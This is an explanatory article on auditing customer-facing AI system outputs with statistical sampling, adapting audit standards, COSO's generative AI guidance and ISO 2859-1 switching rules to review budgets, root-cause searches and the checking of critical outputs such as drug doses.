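The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British text of the international standard on audit sampling, requires an auditor who finds an error to investigate its nature and cause and consider what else it affects. If several errors share a feature, such as a type of transaction, a location or a period of time, the auditor may then identify and check every item with that feature. For AI outputs, the feature might be a language, a document template or a model version.

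The standard allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor needs additional checks to establish with a "high degree of certainty" that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. Even then, the auditor leaves the error out only when projecting the sample's errors to the unchecked items, and still adds its effect to the total.

An auditor can seldom dismiss an AI error as unrepresentative of the unchecked outputs. Suppose a model gives a customer the wrong refund date, then gives the right one in 50 further runs of the same question. A slip that happens by chance can happen in any answer, so this error represents the unchecked outputs well. The auditor has a better case for dismissing an answer that a network failure cut short, if the logs show that the failure affected only 12 outputs and someone has checked all 12.

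The standard also covers items the auditor cannot check, for example because the documents are lost. If no alternative check is possible, the item counts as an error. Suppose a reviewer of 200 AI answers finds three wrong and cannot verify another eight. Counting the eight as correct gives an error rate of 1.5%, and counting them as errors gives 5.5%. An auditor should at least report both figures.

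### Why one test is enough for a program but not for a model

A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as matching an invoice to an order before paying it. In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, gave an example in its *Auditing Standard No. 2*. A company's software matched customers' payments to their accounts, and an employee dealt with the payments it could not match. The auditor followed a single payment through the software, because computer controls "operate in a systematic manner", but repeated the employee's work on 25 daily reports.

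The single test depended on the auditor having compared the dates of the program files with the date of installation, and having tested how the company controlled changes to its programs and access to its data.

The PCAOB has since replaced that standard. The current one, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, goes further by letting an auditor test an automated control once and rely on it in later years, provided that the company's controls over program changes are still effective and the auditor verifies that this control has not changed. AUASB's *ASA 330*, the Australian text of the international standard on testing controls, cites the "inherent consistency of IT processing" as the reason, but still requires a new test at least every third year.

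A program that matches one payment by customer number and amount will match the next one the same way, but a language model can answer the same question differently on another run or when the wording changes. In Ding's data, even reordering the answer options often changed the answer. At 95% confidence, one correct, randomly selected output is consistent with an error rate of up to 95%, and 25 correct ones are consistent with a rate of up to 11%.

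Verifying that a model has not changed is also hard. The PCAOB regards a control as suitable for a single test if the application is stable and a reliable record shows when someone last compiled the program. A customer who reaches a model through a provider's interface normally has no such record, and the provider may not announce a change. The PCAOB also notes that a control may depend on data outside the program, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. An AI system similarly depends on its instructions and the documents it looks up.

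One or two tests may still be enough for the ordinary software around a model. If a fixed rule blocks every refund above $500 that the model proposes, an auditor can test one refund just above the limit and one just below it, then check that nobody changes the rule.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, a private body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (COSO, February 2026) extends the framework to systems such as language models, which it calls "probabilistic, not deterministic". It advises companies to treat the systems' outputs as claims that need validation. The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) expects external auditors to refer to the guidance increasingly when they evaluate controls that use AI.

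How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the matches from the AI's output alone, the company relies on it and should record the prompt, settings and model version, justify its sampling, and document how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries, COSO doesn't count this as relying on the AI, and the company may need less evidence.

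This distinction overstates what samples show. An employee who redoes 50 of 10,000 matches replaces the AI's judgement on only those 50. The company still relies on the AI for the other 9,950, and its evidence about them depends on how the employee chose the 50 and how many of them the AI got wrong.

COSO lists comparison between independent models as one way to validate outputs. When two models disagree, an auditor has good reason to check the output, but models often share errors, so agreement is weak evidence that the output is right.

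COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change from a single pass or fail to acceptable ranges on several measures. Auditors already accept some errors, because the PCAOB standard allows a control to be effective without working perfectly. But an average can hide a flaw that affects one kind of input, so an organisation also needs a limit for each kind.

### Reacting to a run of bad lots

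ISO 2859-1 is the international standard for accepting or rejecting lots by sampling. Its use is not confined to factory goods: the edition that ISO (1999) published named "data or records" and administrative procedures too. Under the current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the amount of inspection depends on the producer's recent record. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the main steps:

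- Inspection becomes stricter when the inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row.
- It returns to normal after five accepted lots in a row.
- Sampling inspection stops altogether if the inspector rejects five lots during the stricter stage.

The auditor waits for a second rejection because good lots sometimes fail by chance. If 3.4% of acceptable lots fail, as in the plan with 134 checks, two or more of any five acceptable lots will fail only about 1% of the time.

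An AI system can produce many outputs while an auditor waits for a second rejected lot. If each lot is a week's 100,000 outputs, the second rejection comes after at least 200,000 outputs. One rejected lot is therefore enough reason to look for a shared cause, while the switching rule is a sensible guide to how much sampling to do in the following weeks. The final step applies directly to AI systems, so an organisation that keeps rejecting a system's output should stop using samples to approve it until somebody has fixed the system.

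ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. If the lots come from different producers or processes, ISO applies the scheme to each process separately. The AUASB similarly tells auditors to consider each control separately if a company used substantially different controls during the year. For an AI system, a new model version or set of instructions counts as a new process, even if the product keeps its name.

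The 2026 edition adds a procedure for not inspecting randomly chosen lots when quality has been consistently good. It suits a stable factory better than an AI system, because a good record before an update doesn't rule out a fault in the update. An organisation that skips a week's inspection has no evidence about that week's outputs.

### Dividing 500 reviews a week

Suppose a customer-service system gives 100,000 answers a week, 2% of them normally wrong, and the organisation can review 500. Its records sort the answers into 12 types, ten of which are rare, at 0.5% of answers each. The organisation also released a new version of the system this week. Below is one way to divide the reviews, with the limits at 95% confidence.

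| Part of the budget | Reviews | What it shows if no errors turn up | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random base | 200 | Fewer than 1.5% of the week's answers are wrong | Flaws that affect one answer in 1,000 |
| Minimum for each rare type | 100 (ten per type) | Fewer than 26% of that type's answers are wrong | Flaws in kinds of input that nobody records |
| First answers after a change | 60 | Fewer than 5% of those answers are wrong | Small rises, and faults that take time to appear |
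| Targeted checks | 80 | Fewer than 4% of the suspicious answers are wrong | Flaws that give no warning sign |
| Repeat checks by a second reviewer | 60 | The first reviewer wrongly passed fewer than 5% | Errors that both reviewers overlook |

The auditor estimates the overall error rate from the random base. At a true rate of 2%, the estimate's standard error is about one percentage point, compared with 0.6 points if all 500 reviews were random. The estimate becomes more precise as weekly checks accumulate. If 13 weeks of random checks all came back clean, the average error rate over that quarter would be below 0.12%. That conclusion would hold even if the system had changed during the quarter, but it would not extend to the next quarter.

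To check the new version, the organisation first releases it for 1,000 answers and reviews a random 60 of them the same day. Four or more errors raise an alarm. A version that is no worse than the old one causes a false alarm 3% of the time. A version with a 10% error rate triggers the alarm 86% of the time, but one with a 4% rate does so only 22% of the time. In weeks without a change, the organisation uses the 60 reviews for the random base.

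The auditor picks the targeted checks from answers with a warning sign, such as a complaint, a repeated question or an unfamiliar document format. Suppose 5,000 answers, or 5% of the total, have one. A targeted check is then more likely than a random one to find a flaw if more than 5% of the flawed answers have a warning sign. Auditors should also change which signs they use from time to time. The PCAOB requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable.

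The second reviewer repeats 60 checks, chosen at random from those in the random base that the first reviewer passed. This reviewer should be on a different team and review blind, without seeing the first verdict. Two people who rely on the same outdated manual will make the same mistake, so the second reviewer also needs a separate source for the rules.

The next table compares this division with 500 random reviews by one person. It gives the chance of finding at least one of the errors in the first week, counting only the part of the budget most likely to find one.

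| Flaw | 500 random reviews | Divided budget | Part that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all answers are wrong | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | Random base |
| Half of one rare type's answers are wrong | 71% | 99.9% | Minimum for each type |
| The new version is wrong 10% of the time and has given 1,000 answers | 39% | 99.8% | First answers after a change |
| 100 answers are wrong, all with a warning sign | 39% | 80% | Targeted checks |
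| 100 answers are wrong, none with a warning sign | 39% | 18% | Random base |
| 5% of answers are wrong in a way the first reviewer never notices | 0% | 95% | Repeat checks |

Dividing the budget among different kinds of check somewhat lowers the chance of finding a rare flaw that nobody suspects, but greatly raises the chance of finding flaws whose type, timing or warning signs are known. The right division depends on the organisation. One that rarely changes its system needs fewer checks of new versions, and one whose reviewers have often disagreed needs more repeat checks.

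### From one error to all the errors like it

Suppose reviewers check ten answers about warranties, one of the rare types, and find four wrong. All four told customers who bought before 2025 that the current warranty terms applied to them. The six correct answers are mostly about newer purchases.

The auditor first defines the shared feature in terms the organisation can search for, here a warranty question about a purchase before 2025. A search finds that 250 of the week's 500 warranty answers have this feature. The reviewers check all 250 and find that 200 are wrong.

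The auditor's definition of the faulty group may be too narrow. The system might also quote the wrong terms when customers with older products ask about repairs or returns, so the auditor should sample the answers most similar to the faulty ones. If there are 2,000 of these and 150 random checks find no such error, probably fewer than about 40 have the fault. Checks spread over all the remaining answers would be much less informative, because even if 300 found no error, nearly 1,000 more answers could still have the same fault.

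The auditor also has to find out when the fault began. If it began in the last 26 weeks and has persisted since, the auditor can test the middle week, discard the half that cannot contain the start, and repeat. Five rounds identify the week it began. Since 80% of the answers with the feature are wrong, checking three of them from a week with the fault will turn up an error 99% of the time, so the whole search takes about 15 checks. If the fault comes and goes, this method doesn't work, and the auditor has to test every week.

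If the fault began eight weeks ago, about 2,000 answers have the feature and 1,600 of them are wrong. Reviewing them all would use four weeks' budget. But a shared cause makes correction easier, because the organisation can send the right terms to all 2,000 customers without checking which of them received a wrong answer. It must also find the customers who lost something because of a wrong answer, such as those who paid for a repair that the old warranty covered.

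COSO recommends a log that records each problem, its root cause, the correction and the results of follow-up tests. The possible causes it names include vendor changes and faults in settings, prompts, data and document retrieval. In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and it worked well on clean PDFs but badly on scanned faxes. The team added a program that recognises document types and sent uncertain faxes to people. Later, quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. With quarterly monitoring, though, such a fault could go unnoticed for almost three months.

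### Restarting the estimate

After the correction, the auditor needs a new estimate for the week. Suppose the random base of 200 answers contained four errors, one of them about an old warranty. For the warranty answers, the auditor uses the exact count from the full search, which found 200 wrong answers. The other 199 checks contained three errors, or 1.5%, which implies about 1,500 wrong answers among the remaining 99,750. The system therefore gave about 1,700 wrong answers that week, and about 1,500 of them remain uncorrected.

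This calculation is sound because the reviewers found the warranty fault through the separate checks of that type. It would be misleading if the auditor found a distinctive feature in each of the three remaining errors, corrected every answer with those features and then reported that the sample contained no other errors. Almost any error has some distinctive feature, so an auditor who removes errors this way will always end up with a clean sample. After such corrections, the auditor has to draw a new random sample from the other answers.

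Correcting the cause creates a new version, so the estimate for future weeks has to start over. The auditor can use the review budget for new versions, and should add some checks of the corrected feature. If the correction had no effect, 80% of those answers will still be wrong, and three checks will probably reveal it. Showing that the failure rate has fallen below 5% takes about 60 checks without an error.

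In the PCAOB example from 2004, an auditor who found one error in a sample of 25 payments would look for its root cause and test more payments. After a second error, the auditor would conclude that the control was not effective. This rule would be too strict if applied to every AI error, because with a normal error rate of 2%, 91% of random samples of 200 contain at least two errors. It works better for errors with the same cause. One wrong answer about an old warranty should lead to a search, and if another appears after the correction, the correction was incomplete.

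### When sampling is the wrong tool

Sampling cannot protect an organisation that cannot accept even one error. If one of the week's 100,000 answers is wrong, 500 random reviews have a 0.5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require 95,000 reviews. Targeting helps only if the auditor knows where to look. ISO has a separate clause for critical defects, and Dodge and Romig doubted that sampling was suitable for vitally important characteristics.

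The organisation can instead check every output that could cause such harm. At two minutes each, checking all 100,000 answers would take about 83 people working full time. But perhaps only 300 answers a week mention a drug dose, and a pharmacist can check all of those before anyone receives them. These 300 checks need their own budget, since they would otherwise take more than half of the 500 reviews. Even so, if 1% of the doses are wrong and the pharmacist catches 95% of the errors, a wrong dose gets through about once every seven weeks. A fixed rule that blocks doses above a safe maximum would stop some of these, and the auditor can test it in the ordinary way.

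Another option is to make the action reversible. An AI system can draft an email for a person to send, hold a payment for two days, or move a file to an archive instead of deleting it. An error then does little harm if someone notices it in time, for example through a nightly comparison with bank records. If nobody looks during the two days, holding the payment only delays the loss. This doesn't work for advice on a drug dose, because the patient may take the dose before anyone can withdraw the advice.

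COSO describes an AI system that posts an accounting entry by itself only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends all other entries to a person. This directs people's attention well, but a model can assign high confidence to a whole class of wrong entries, and none of them would reach a person. The organisation should therefore also sample the entries that the system posts by itself.

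A random sample is too weak to show that the rule for selecting dangerous outputs missed none. If the organisation checks 300 of the 99,700 answers that did not go to the pharmacist and none mentions a dose, nearly 1,000 of the others could still mention one. Searching all the answers for numbers followed by units such as "mg" takes almost no effort and would find most of them.
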